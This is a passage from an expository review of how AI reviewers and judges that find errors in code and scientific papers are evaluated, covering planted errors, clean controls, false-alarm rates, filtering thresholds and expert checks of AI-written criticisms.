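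On the clean models, GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs. The first problem listed passed the check in 6 of those runs and was not found in 11. On flawed models, the planted flaw came first in 68 of 72 runs. Reading only the first item would therefore work well for a model with a serious flaw, but users need the audit because they don't already know which models have one.

Liu and Yang also wrote an audit script that used no AI. It found all 24 planted flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The comparison strongly favours the script, because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors. The script also measured problems the same way as the check, with thresholds at least as strict, so its reports were almost certain to pass. Liu and Yang had also revised the script after an early version found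 no planted subgroups in a trial on simulated outcomes.

The script's perfect score shows that queries alone were enough to find every flaw, but it is weak evidence of how a script would do on a flaw its writers hadn't anticipated. GPT-6 Astra's result has the same limitation to a lesser degree, because its prompt named the three kinds of problem.

### Controls that resemble the faulty items

A clean control is more informative when it closely resembles a faulty item, because the reviewer can't tell them apart by some superficial feature. Shah and colleagues built their test of AI judges around this idea. For each of 48 internet standards that a newer one had replaced, they prepared four answers to questions about which document specified something on a given date:

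| Answer | Document cited | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | The old standard, after its replacement | No |
| Control | The new standard, on the same date | Yes |
| Date control | The old standard, before its replacement | Yes |
| Decoy | A different old standard, which a newer one updated but did not replace | Yes |

The fault and the date control differ only in the date of the question, so a judge that flags documents just for being old will flag both. The smaller open model in the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B, flagged 42 of 48 faults and 43 of 48 date controls. Adding two worked examples to its prompt reduced the false alarms on the date controls to 5.

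The decoys test whether a judge assumes that any newer document on the same subject is a replacement. Four judges each flagged between 6 and 9 of the 48 decoys. In every case the older and newer documents had nearly identical titles, so the judges may have relied partly on the titles. Some of the false alarms are debatable. For example, all four judges objected to citing an older routing standard when a newer document had introduced version 1 of the protocol. The publisher still lists the older standard as in force, but a reader could reasonably prefer the newer one.

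Shah and colleagues then gave the judges a record of which standards had been replaced. With a correct record, the judges caught at least 47 of the 48 faults, but a simple lookup could have done the same. They next removed half the replacements from the record. Of the 24 affected faults, GPT-5.5 caught 23 without any record but only 9 with the incomplete one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 23 to 1.

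When warned that the record was incomplete, they returned to 23 and 22, but their false alarms on decoys also returned, rising from none to 8 and 6. Results from a test that supplies accurate reference material may therefore depend more on the material than on the reviewer.

### Similar catch rates, different false alarms

The climate-policy audit by Zhang and colleagues shows how misleading a catch rate can be without error-free controls. Their system, ARGUS, reads studies that compare changes over time in places with and without a policy. It rates how well each study supports eleven requirements of that method, such as the assumption that the places would have followed similar trends without the policy.

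The researchers wrote one short, artificial study with supporting evidence for all eleven requirements. They then made 22 versions in which a rewritten passage introduced a flaw, and ran ARGUS with four AI models:

| Model | Flaws caught, of 22 | Clean version flagged, of 22 | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 2 | 82 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 4 | 73 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 6 | 68 points |
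| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 18 | 18 points |

Claude caught every flaw but also objected to the same part of the clean study in 18 of the 22 pairs.

The false alarm counts are much less precise than they appear. All 22 pairs use the same clean study, with two flaws for each of the eleven requirements. Claude's 18 false alarms therefore amount to objections on nine requirements, and GPT-4o's two amount to an objection on one. A different clean study might produce a different ranking. Claude's nine objections are also wrong only if we accept the researchers' view that their short study contained enough evidence.

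### Checking the planted errors and the matching

People can write and check a few dozen planted errors by hand, but larger tests usually rely on AI models for both planting and scoring. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used models for both steps on a large scale, then measured how often each step went wrong.

The benchmark starts with papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. An AI model listed the main claims of each paper and altered the text to undermine one of them. It then discarded errors that it judged invalid or too easy, along with any that a fresh copy of the same model could find. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors, of which 632 passed these filters. The final benchmark also includes errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and has 713 altered papers, each with one planted error.

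People checked 118 of the planted errors and judged 110 (93%) to be valid. Most of the others restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper. A reviewer who correctly ignores an invalid error is marked down for missing it, so even a perfect reviewer would score only about 93%.

The automatic scoring counts an error as found if a passage quoted by the reviewer overlaps enough with the affected text, or if an AI judge labels it a match. Two annotators independently checked 285 decisions about whether a model had found the error, and agreed with each other on 253. Among those 253, the automatic scoring credited 6 finds that the annotators rejected and missed 1 that they accepted.

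That gives it a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 97%. GPT-5 scored highest of the five models tested, at 39.1%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would lower this only to about 38%. The real scoring error is probably somewhat larger, since the calculation leaves out the 32 cases on which the annotators disagreed, and those are likely to be hard for a program too. The scoring also checks for the right passage, so a model could get credit for quoting it without understanding what was wrong.

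FLAWS doesn't measure a veridicality rate, because it counted only passages about the planted error. Each model could return up to ten passages per paper, and GPT-5 typically returned nine. If a model used some of its ten passages on real errors already in the paper, it had fewer left for the planted one. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers partly to reduce this problem.

### Planted errors differ from natural ones

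A review system that finds planted errors may do much worse on natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested the same system on both. It caught more than 70% of planted contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. On papers that their authors had withdrawn, it identified the stated error only 16% of the time, or 26% under a looser matching rule.

Some of this gap has other causes. The planted errors were in AI papers, while most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics. Withdrawal notes can also be vague. One note blamed a flaw in "Lemma 9", and the system had questioned the proof of that lemma, but the AI judge didn't count this as an exact match. Still, the planted errors may have been easier to spot. People who read 50 of them rated 34% as not fitting the surrounding sentences.

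Making each planted error look natural would not fully solve this, because the set as a whole could still be unrepresentative of real errors. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compares AI-written programs containing mistakes with programs by real students. Annotators took 164 of the 196 AI-written programs for human work and rated their errors as more plausible than the students'. But 68% of the AI-written errors were faulty conditions or boundaries, while the students' errors were more varied, with 28% falling into a miscellaneous category. Litvak raises a related problem with the psychology benchmark, which spreads its errors evenly across categories even though nobody knows how common each category is in real papers.

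The false-alarm rate on artificial controls may not hold for natural material either. With GPT-4o, ARGUS raised a concern about only one of the eleven requirements in the artificial clean study. On five real economics papers, it gave 33 ratings, 25 of which were more severe than the ratings two human annotators had agreed on. Its search often returned only loosely relevant passages, and it then treated the evidence as missing from the paper.

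### Clean items may contain errors

A "clean" paper is usually one to which nobody has added an error, but it may still contain its authors' own mistakes. An evaluator who counts every error reported in it as false will penalise a reviewer for finding them. Benchmarks that use existing labels can have the same problem when a faulty item is labelled as correct.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, checked the problems that AI reviewers reported in original papers instead of assuming those papers were error-free. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning, and had the reviewers read both the copies and the originals. For most of the reviewers, fewer than 10% of the problems reported in the originals were clearly false. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, reported 106 problems in the astrophysics originals,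 only 3 of which were clearly false. Assuming those originals were error-free would have meant counting all 106 as false.

These low rates are not comparable with the 60% in the clinical audit. Zubeldia and colleagues counted a claim as false only if the check clearly rejected it, so ambiguous claims did not count against the reviewer. An AI model had also removed tentative claims beforehand. By contrast, Liu and Yang counted every checkable claim as false unless it passed.

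The method of checking may also affect the measured rate of false claims. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical claims about the astrophysics papers and 67% of those about the machine learning papers were found false, compared with 3% of general criticisms. Software tested the mathematical claims, while a panel of AI models judged the general ones. The reviewers may be worse at mathematics, but the panel may also have missed more false claims than the software did. Zubeldia and colleagues compared their AI judges with a person on only one paper, and only on whether a reviewer had found the planted errors.

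## Experiments that make a reviewer report more or fewer errors

A reviewer who lists twenty problems is more likely than one who lists two to include a planted error, but also more likely to include an error that doesn't exist. Several research teams have kept the material the same and changed how much the reviewer reports, using search, instructions, extra reasoning or repeated readings. Some of these changes reduce missed errors only by adding false ones, while others make the reviewer more accurate.

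### CriticGPT

OpenAI's 2024 experiments with CriticGPT are an early, detailed example. The models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same trade-off between finding more real errors and reporting fewer false ones.

Contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to add subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on four main attributes:

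- whether it caught the inserted bug
- whether it covered every clear and severe problem
- whether it contained any hallucinated bugs or nitpicks
- how helpful it was overall

McAleese and colleagues compared critiques by models and human reviewers on inserted bugs and on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had written and a contractor had already caught. The models caught far more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. On the natural bugs, however, the models' critiques contained hallucinated bugs and nitpicks much more often than the human critiques. CriticGPT's critiques had fewer of them than ChatGPT's.

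Length probably explains part of the difference. Contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique but made fewer comments than the models. Human critiques in the training data averaged 126 tokens (word fragments), compared with 310 for the models' critiques. Raters marked whether a critique contained at least one fake problem, which counts against long critiques even if their claims are equally reliable. If one claim in ten is false, a critique with two claims has a 19% chance of containing a false one and a critique with five has a 41% chance, although the veridicality rate is 90% in both cases. The ratings therefore show how many critiques contained a false claim, but not what share of the claims were false.

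### A search that controls the length of a critique

McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that could make CriticGPT's critiques longer or shorter without retraining it:

1. The program adds the marker that opens a quotation, which forces CriticGPT to quote a passage of the code and comment on it. CriticGPT writes four versions.
2. A reward model, trained to predict the contractors' overall ratings, scores the versions. The program keeps the best two.
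3. The program adds another quotation marker to each of the two, and CriticGPT writes four continuations of each. The reward model again picks the best two, and the program repeats this step until it has completed four rounds.
4. The rounds produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The program chooses the one with the highest total score:

Total score = reward + length modifier × number of highlights

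A highlight is a quoted passage with its comment. Suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward of 1.0, and another has five highlights and a reward of 0.7. With a length modifier of 0.05, the short critique scores higher, 1.10 to 0.95, but raising the modifier to 0.2 puts the long one ahead, 1.7 to 1.4.

McAleese and colleagues tried four modifiers, with which CriticGPT's critiques averaged two, three, four and five highlights. With larger modifiers, the critiques were more often comprehensive but also more often contained spurious claims. Plotting these two rates against each other gives a curve, and each modifier corresponds to a point on it.

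Training changed the curve itself. The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but ChatGPT never reached CriticGPT's low rates of spurious claims. McAleese and colleagues could not say which point on the curve was best for training other models with the critiques, because testing each point would have required a separate training run, which was too expensive.

### People working with CriticGPT

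In another condition, contractors edited a critique written by CriticGPT. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and their rate of spurious claims was between the two. They also contained fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT's own critiques at the same level of comprehensiveness, whatever the model's length setting. The contractors must therefore have been fairly good at choosing which comments to delete.

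OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on a large sample of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, 6% got a similarly poor rating.

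CriticGPT had selected the answers behind the 24% figure, and they may have contained more errors to begin with, so the figure does not show that critiques make people four times as likely to notice an error. Some people may also have accepted a false claim because the critique was persuasive. Some of the other 76% of the critiques may have been correct, since a real but minor problem would not have lowered the rating much.

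McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. Seeing critiques from an early critic model made no significant difference to their accuracy.

### More reasoning effort

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested whether a reviewer that reasons for longer catches more errors without making more false claims. They used 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but stronger tests and a later check of the labels classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models, which could run code but could not see the stronger tests, reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort.

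| Model and effort | Wrong patches rejected, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Share of rejections that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5, low | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| Opus 5.5, high | 30 | 2 | 94% |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 19 | 2 | 90% |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 22 | 3 | 88% |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 28 | 3 | 90% |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 12 | 2 | 86% |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 20 | 7 | 74% |
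| Haiku 5.5, high | 27 | 4 | 87% |

At high effort, Opus caught 12 more wrong patches than at low effort and raised no additional false alarms. The last column hardly changes because most of the patches in the sample were wrong. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django patches that pass the original tests is wrong. At that prevalence, the share of Opus's rejections that were right would rise from 53% at low effort to 66% at high effort.

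Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low effort, at a cost of $0.41 each, but high effort caught only one more than medium, for $2.30. Haiku had its highest false alarm rate at medium effort, although the difference between seven false alarms and four could easily be chance.

Shen and colleagues also had AI models classify the reviews' claims. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, only one described a defect that doesn't occur. Eighteen described a real defect that the official fix shares, and five described a real defect outside the scope of the bug report. Of the remaining three, one described a real defect within that scope and two made claims that could not be settled. A developer might well want to know about many of these real defects, even though the patch counts as correct.

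In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the tested defect in its comments but decided that it wasn't grounds for rejection. With a different threshold for rejection, the models might have rejected many of these patches without being any better at finding bugs.

That decision may sometimes have been right, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required what the failing test checked. When Shen and colleagues removed those patches, every model still caught more at high effort than at low effort, but none of the differences met the study's standard for significance. No person checked the AI models' classifications, so the counts of what the reviews claimed are tentative too.

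### Repeated readings

Another way to get more claims is to have the model read the same material several times and combine the results. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) did this with short Python programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. All the programs passed the tests that Haiku could see. Hidden tests then identified 110 defective programs, and Dong drew 150 controls from the programs that passed the hidden tests too. An auditor model graded each of its objections as blocking or advisory, and a program counted as flagged if any reading produced a blocking objection.

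| Auditor | Readings | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | 10.7% | about 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Three models combined | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% |

If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each defect, eight readings would have caught 60% of the defects. They caught half as many because the auditor kept finding the same ones. The eighth reading still added about two percentage points, so Dong could not determine the limit.

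The extra readings also made each flag less reliable. About 11% of the programs that passed the visible tests were defective. At that rate, 22% of the programs flagged after one reading would be defective, compared with 19% after eight readings and 14% for the three models combined.

These figures also depend on which objections count. When only blocking objections counted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 3.6% of the 110 defective programs over eight readings, while GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 30.0%. When advisory objections counted too, Claude flagged 59.1% and GPT-5.6 Terra 34.5%, but Claude's false alarms rose from 3.3% to 34.0% of the correct programs. Dong concludes that "a recall number is an operating point", meaning one of many balances between misses and false alarms. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Claude ran on a setting that made its readings nearly identical, so it had less to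 gain from repeated readings.

Instructions also had large effects. Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to find what the visible tests did not cover, which raised the share of defective programs flagged by 30.9 points and the share of correct programs flagged by 20.7 points. Recall rose about 1.5 points for each point of false alarms, close to the 1.7 for additional readings. The added sentence seems to have made the auditor flag more programs without making it much better at telling defective programs from correct ones.

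A clearer task description did make the auditor better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. In a separate test on scientific code, each program implemented one step of a larger problem, but the original prompt began with the whole problem, and the auditor sometimes flagged a correct step for not solving all of it. After Dong rewrote the prompt to name the step, the auditor flagged 36.0% of correct programs instead of 68.7%, and 72.8% of incorrect programs instead of 87.7%. The gap between the two rates almost doubled, from 19 to 37 points.

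An AI agent designed and ran Dong's studies under Dong's direction, and no person rated any of the findings. Tests, rather than an AI model, classified the programs as defective or correct, but "correct" means only that a program passed those tests.

### What a filter discards

Filters reduce the number of errors reported. The reviewer produces many candidate claims, and a person or program removes the doubtful ones before anyone else sees them. Researchers in pattern recognition studied the same problem in systems that could decline to classify an item. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes how such a system's error rate relates to how often it declines. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) calls this the risk-coverage trade-off.

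El-Yaniv and Wiener define *coverage* as the share of items that the system answers and *risk* as its average loss on those items. For error claims, coverage is the share of candidates that the filter keeps, and risk is the share of kept claims that are false, or 1 − V. They point out that a system can reach zero risk by rejecting everything. A low risk is therefore not very informative unless the coverage is published with it.

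Suppose a reviewer has 100 candidate claims, 52 of them real, and a filter sorts them correctly from most to least likely to be real. Moving down the list in groups of 20:

| Claims kept | Chance that a claim in the last group is real | Real claims kept | V | Real claims discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 95% | 19 | 95% | 33 |
| 40 | 80% | 35 | 88% | 17 |
| 60 | 50% | 45 | 75% | 7 |
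| 80 | 25% | 50 | 63% | 2 |
| 100 | 10% | 52 | 52% | 0 |

An evaluator who sees only the V column would choose the top row, where the filter discards 33 of the 52 real errors. Coverage alone doesn't reveal this loss either, because a filter that discards 80 claims might have discarded only false ones. The evaluator therefore still needs to audit the discarded claims.

Kwon describes a real case in which a code-review pipeline began to require agreement between different model families. Its error rate fell, but the number of findings it kept also fell, from eight to six. Kwon treats this as an anecdote because it happened once and without a control.

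The table also assumes that the filter ranks the claims correctly. AI reviewers' own confidence may be a poor guide, so some filters use outside evidence. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) tested criticisms of statistical models against simulated data. A language model wrote a program that calculated some feature of the data, such as its variance, and the system compared the real value with values from many datasets simulated from the statistical model. If the real value was extreme by comparison, the statistical model had probably failed to capture that feature, and the system kept the criticism.

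In one example, a model of radon levels in houses left out the floor where each measurement was taken. The filter reduced 20 criticisms to five. Four identified the missing floor, and the fifth described a real mismatch but not its cause. On artificial data with nothing to find, the system reported problems in a share of datasets close to the significance threshold Li and colleagues chose, so users can control the false alarm rate directly. However, the method works only for claims that a program can test on simulated data, and a strict threshold can discard real problems with small effects.

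### OpenAI's deployed code reviewer

By late 2025, OpenAI was running an AI reviewer on every code change proposed inside the company, and on more than 100,000 external changes a day. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that a slow or noisy safety tool protects nothing, because people stop using it. They therefore favoured precision, accepting "modestly reduced recall" in return for developers' trust.

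Instructions alone could move this reviewer along the trade-off curve. Trębacz and colleagues varied them from reporting only severe problems it was sure of to reporting everything it could find. Other changes improved the curve itself. GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. Training it specifically for code review helped further.

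Another experiment varied how much computation the reviewer could use. Even with little computation, the reviewer found many of the serious problems in a set that developers had already confirmed. More computation mainly reduced false alarms. But the set contained only known problems, so it could not show whether any new claims the reviewer made with more computation were real.

Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This helps show whether the comments are worth reading, but it doesn't measure how many are true, because a developer might postpone fixing a real problem or make a harmless change in response to a false one.

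### A cost rule for reporting a claim

Trębacz and colleagues judge a comment by its expected benefit minus its expected costs. Let q be the probability that a claim is real, B the cost that a real finding saves, C the cost of checking the claim, and H the additional harm if it is false. The expected value of reporting it is

q × B − C − (1 − q) × H

This is positive when

q > (C + H) / (B + H)

Suppose checking a claim takes 10 minutes, close to the average in Kim and colleagues' study of paper reviews, a false alarm causes another 10 minutes of harm, and a real finding saves an hour. The threshold is then 20/70, or 29%, so the reviewer in the table above should report its top 60 claims.

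The rule applies to each claim, not to the average, so the reviewer should not report all 80, even though 63% of them are real, far above the threshold. In the group from 61 to 80, the five real claims would save five hours. Checking all 20 would take 3 hours 20 minutes, and the 15 false ones would cause another 2 hours 30 minutes of harm, for a net loss of 50 minutes.

The best threshold changes with the stakes:

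| What changes | Threshold for q | Claims to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing: a real finding saves 1 hour | 29% | 60 |
| A real finding saves 10 hours | 3% | All 100 |
| A real finding saves 8 minutes | Over 100% | None |
| Checking takes 1 hour instead of 10 minutes | 100% | None |

In the third row, a claim isn't worth reporting even if it is certainly true, because checking it takes more time than it saves. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

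The last row is plausible. Trębacz, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalls several comments that looked wrong until an hour of investigation showed they were right. Even experienced engineers OpenAI hired to judge the comments found it hard, because the code wasn't theirs.

Teams that can't assign a cost to a missed error can instead set a maximum share of false claims and keep as many claims as possible, or set a minimum number of claims and minimize the false share. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that these two approaches and the cost-based one lead to the same strategy, which is to rank the items by expected loss and cut the list at some point. A reviewer whose probabilities are too high or too low can still follow this strategy if they rank the claims correctly. Using the cost formula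 directly also requires accurate probabilities.

### Strict or generous reporting

The cost rule treats claims as independent, but the argument for strict reporting is strongest when they aren't. After several false alarms, a developer may stop reading the comments and miss the next real error, so H grows with the number of false claims. Strict reporting is also risky, because people may treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz reports that some developers have begun to rely on the reviewer this way.

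The argument for generous reporting is that a reader can dismiss a false claim but can't recover a real one that a filter removed. Kwon quotes the instructions for a filter in a commercial code-review tool, according to which removing a correct comment "silently destroys a real finding", while an incorrect one takes only a few seconds of attention. Kwon adds that the tool keeps no record of the comments it removes. The instructions are right about lost findings, but "a few seconds" seems too optimistic given how long people took to check claims at OpenAI and in Kim and colleagues' study.

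Shen and colleagues also lean towards catching more wrong patches when a reviewer decides whether code may be merged, because accepting a wrong patch usually does more harm than rejecting a correct one. They recommend that evaluators decide before a study begins how much worse one mistake is than the other and what share of patches they expect to be wrong.

Trębacz and colleagues favour reporting errors liberally during training, when an automatic checker grades a model's code and no person has to read each claim. They consider an over-sensitive checker acceptable in this setting, but warn that a model trained too hard on its grades may become overly cautious. McAleese and colleagues also note that consistent biases in the labels could make training worse.

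Whether a reviewer should report more or fewer possible errors depends mostly on what happens to the claims afterward. If a program can easily test each claim, reporting more of them does little harm. If claims go straight to a busy developer, or another system acts on them automatically, a stricter threshold makes more sense. A team can also show readers only the most probable claims, save the rest, and check some of them. In the example with 100 candidates, a filter that selects 40 leaves out 60, of which 17 are real errors. Someone who checked 20 of those 60 at random would expect to find about six real errors.

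## Expert checks of errors reported in real papers

Evaluators who plant errors have a list of them, but there is usually no list of the errors authors made themselves. Someone therefore has to compare each reported error with the paper and decide whether it is real. In most scientific fields, only a specialist can do this.

Retraction and correction notices provide a partial list of known errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI reviewer, PAT, on 26 papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. PAT reported 26 of the 29 errors, while a single call to the same underlying model found 16. Like a test with planted errors, this test measures only recall.

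### A three-step scale

Kim and colleagues, whose study appeared in May 2026, chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals for which the original peer reviews and the manuscript as first submitted were both public. Three AI models reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to the supplementary files and any code. Then 45 scientists, each working on papers in their own field, judged all 2,960 criticisms in the human and AI reviews.

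The scientists judged each criticism in up to three steps:

1. **Correctness.** Is the main point correct and clearly stated? The instructions were to answer "not correct" in case of any slight doubt.
2. **Significance**, for correct criticisms only. A criticism scores 2 if it would help improve the paper, 1 if it is marginal (a typo, for example), and 0 if the reviewer should have left it out.
3. **Evidence**, for correct criticisms that score at least 1. Does the reviewer support the point well enough?

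A criticism is "fully positive" if it is correct, scores 2 for significance and has enough evidence.

In the first step, a criticism counts as "not correct" if it is false or if it is true but badly worded. The correctness rates below are therefore probably somewhat lower than the share of criticisms that were true.

For each paper, the scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer. The figures are averages across papers:

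| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers were correct less often than the top-rated human. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored significantly higher than that human (p = 0.009), and the other two models' scores did not differ significantly from the human's.

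The human rows are less reliable than they appear because the same scientists rated the criticisms and picked the best and worst reviewers. If a scientist happened to rate a reviewer's criticisms generously, that reviewer was more likely to end up in the top row. The AI rows avoid this selection effect because each follows one fixed model across all the papers.

### How a less accurate reviewer can come out ahead

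GPT-5.2 made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but far fewer trivial ones. This table breaks down 100 typical criticisms from each. Its totals differ slightly from the averages above because it pools all the ratings.

| Result | Top-rated human | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not correct | 6 | 13 |
| Correct, but marginal or not significant | 44 | 28 |
| Significant, but too little evidence | 2 | 0 |
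| Fully positive | 48 | 59 |

GPT-5.2 had 7 more criticisms rejected than the human at the first step and 16 fewer at the second. Which is more reliable depends on whether the reader minds false claims more than trivial ones.

The instructions explain some of this difference. Kim and colleagues limited the models to five criticisms per paper and told them to report only significant issues, whereas journal reviewers commonly list small corrections as well. Like any filter, the limit can raise the fully positive share, although Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for the AI. When they later tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, the share was 93.8% with a limit of 5 and 95.5% with a limit of 15, according to an AI checker. The instruction to skip minor issues may have mattered more than the limit.

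A percentage also doesn't show how many good criticisms each reviewer gave the author. The top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings, about twice as many as GPT-5.2's 259. This may be why the scientists, when comparing whole reviews, rated GPT-5.2's review as good as or better than the top-rated human's only 48.6% of the time.

The scientists' written comments suggest that the AI reviewers' weaknesses were mostly in judgement. Of 260 comments about weaknesses, 54 were about criticisms that ignored what is normal in the field, and 46 were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. Another 37 described misreadings in which the AI reviewer said something was missing when it was in the paper. Commenting was optional, so these numbers don't show how common each weakness was.

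### Criticisms that no human reviewer made

Some evaluators avoid the cost of expert judgement by comparing AI reviews with human ones. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) did this for 20 computer architecture papers. An AI model scored how similar each AI comment was to each human comment, and the study counted AI comments that matched no human comment as "false alarms". Wu considers this more objective than asking people to rate the reviews.

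Kim and colleagues' results show why an AI criticism shouldn't count as false just because no human reviewer made it. They estimate that 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews of the same paper. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the criticisms that a human had also made, a difference that could be due to chance. The unmatched criticisms were somewhat less important. The scientists rated 57.6% of the correct ones significant, compared with 63.5% of the correct criticisms that a human had also made.

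Human reviewers would also do badly on a matching test. Only about a quarter of one *Nature* reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's review of the same paper, so the test would count about three-quarters of a typical reviewer's criticisms as false alarms.

The 26% is uncertain, with an interval of 16% to 35%. To compare the reviews, the researchers used an AI model to classify 65,704 pairs of criticisms. They corrected for the model's error rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula, but had measured those rates on only 164 pairs. The model's classifications affect which criticisms the 81.8% includes, but scientists judged whether each one was correct.

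### How often the experts disagreed

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms independently. The two agreed on correctness for 85.8% of 908 criticisms, with a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.82. With most criticisms judged correct, the counts behind these figures, which follow from the published agreement rates, are more informative:

| Verdicts on correctness | Human criticisms | AI criticisms |
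| --- | --- | --- |
| Both experts said correct | 470 | 273 |
| The experts disagreed | 87 | 42 |
| Both said not correct | 11 | 25 |
| Total | 568 | 340 |

Both experts rejected only 11 of the 98 human criticisms that at least one of them rejected. If one expert calls a human reviewer's criticism wrong, a second expert will probably call it right. The experts agreed more often about AI criticisms, where both rejected 25 of the 67 that at least one of them rejected.

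The measured rate therefore depends on how an evaluator treats split verdicts. 80% of the AI criticisms count as correct if both experts must accept them, and 93% do if one is enough. The difference of 12 points (before rounding) is larger than the gap between the top-rated human and any of the AI reviewers.

Small differences between reviewers mean little under these conditions. None of the differences in correctness between the AI models was statistically significant, including GPT-5.2's 2.5-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5. The 6-point gap between GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human was barely significant (p = 0.046).

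The broader finding that AI reviewers make more outright errors is better supported. The two experts agreed in rejecting 7% of the AI criticisms and 2% of the human ones, and one expert's strictness can't explain a rejection by both. Comparing reviewers on the same paper also helps account for strictness, because a strict scientist lowers every reviewer's score on that paper.

That protection fails if a scientist is stricter or more lenient with AI reviewers in particular. The annotation sheets labelled the AI reviews, and their format of claim, quotations and comments would have identified them anyway. The scientists had no training session to practise applying the scale consistently.

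The significance ratings are the least reliable step. The experts chose the same level for only 59.9% of the criticisms that both had called correct, and GPT-5.2's lead on the combined measure comes mostly from these ratings. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one, so the lead is probably not just noise. But the experts could still have rated a polished, well-organised criticism above an equally important one that a human reviewer wrote hastily in a sentence.

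### Mistakes in published AI papers

Experts should find it easier to agree when a claim has a definite answer. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) covers only errors of this kind, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. One GPT-5 model lists possible mistakes in a published paper. A second GPT-5 model removes those it considers false and labels a remaining mistake "potentially substantive" if it could change the paper's results, alter how readers interpret them or seriously confuse a reader.

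They ran the checker on 2,500 papers from three leading AI research venues, and it flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. To measure precision, they sampled 60 papers and examined all 316 mistakes flagged in them. They confirmed 263, or 83.2%.

Some of the confirmed mistakes were serious. One paper included a theorem that a way of encoding graphs always gives different graphs different encodings. The checker objected to a step in the proof, and the person judging the objection then constructed two different graphs with the same encoding, which showed that the theorem itself was false. Another confirmed mistake was a mismatch between 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table.

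False claims often came from converting the PDF to text. In one case the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported the altered formula as an error in the paper. In another, the checker misread the indentation of an algorithm and attached an "else" to the wrong condition. Bianchi and colleagues say such cases are fairly easy to recognise from the checker's explanation.

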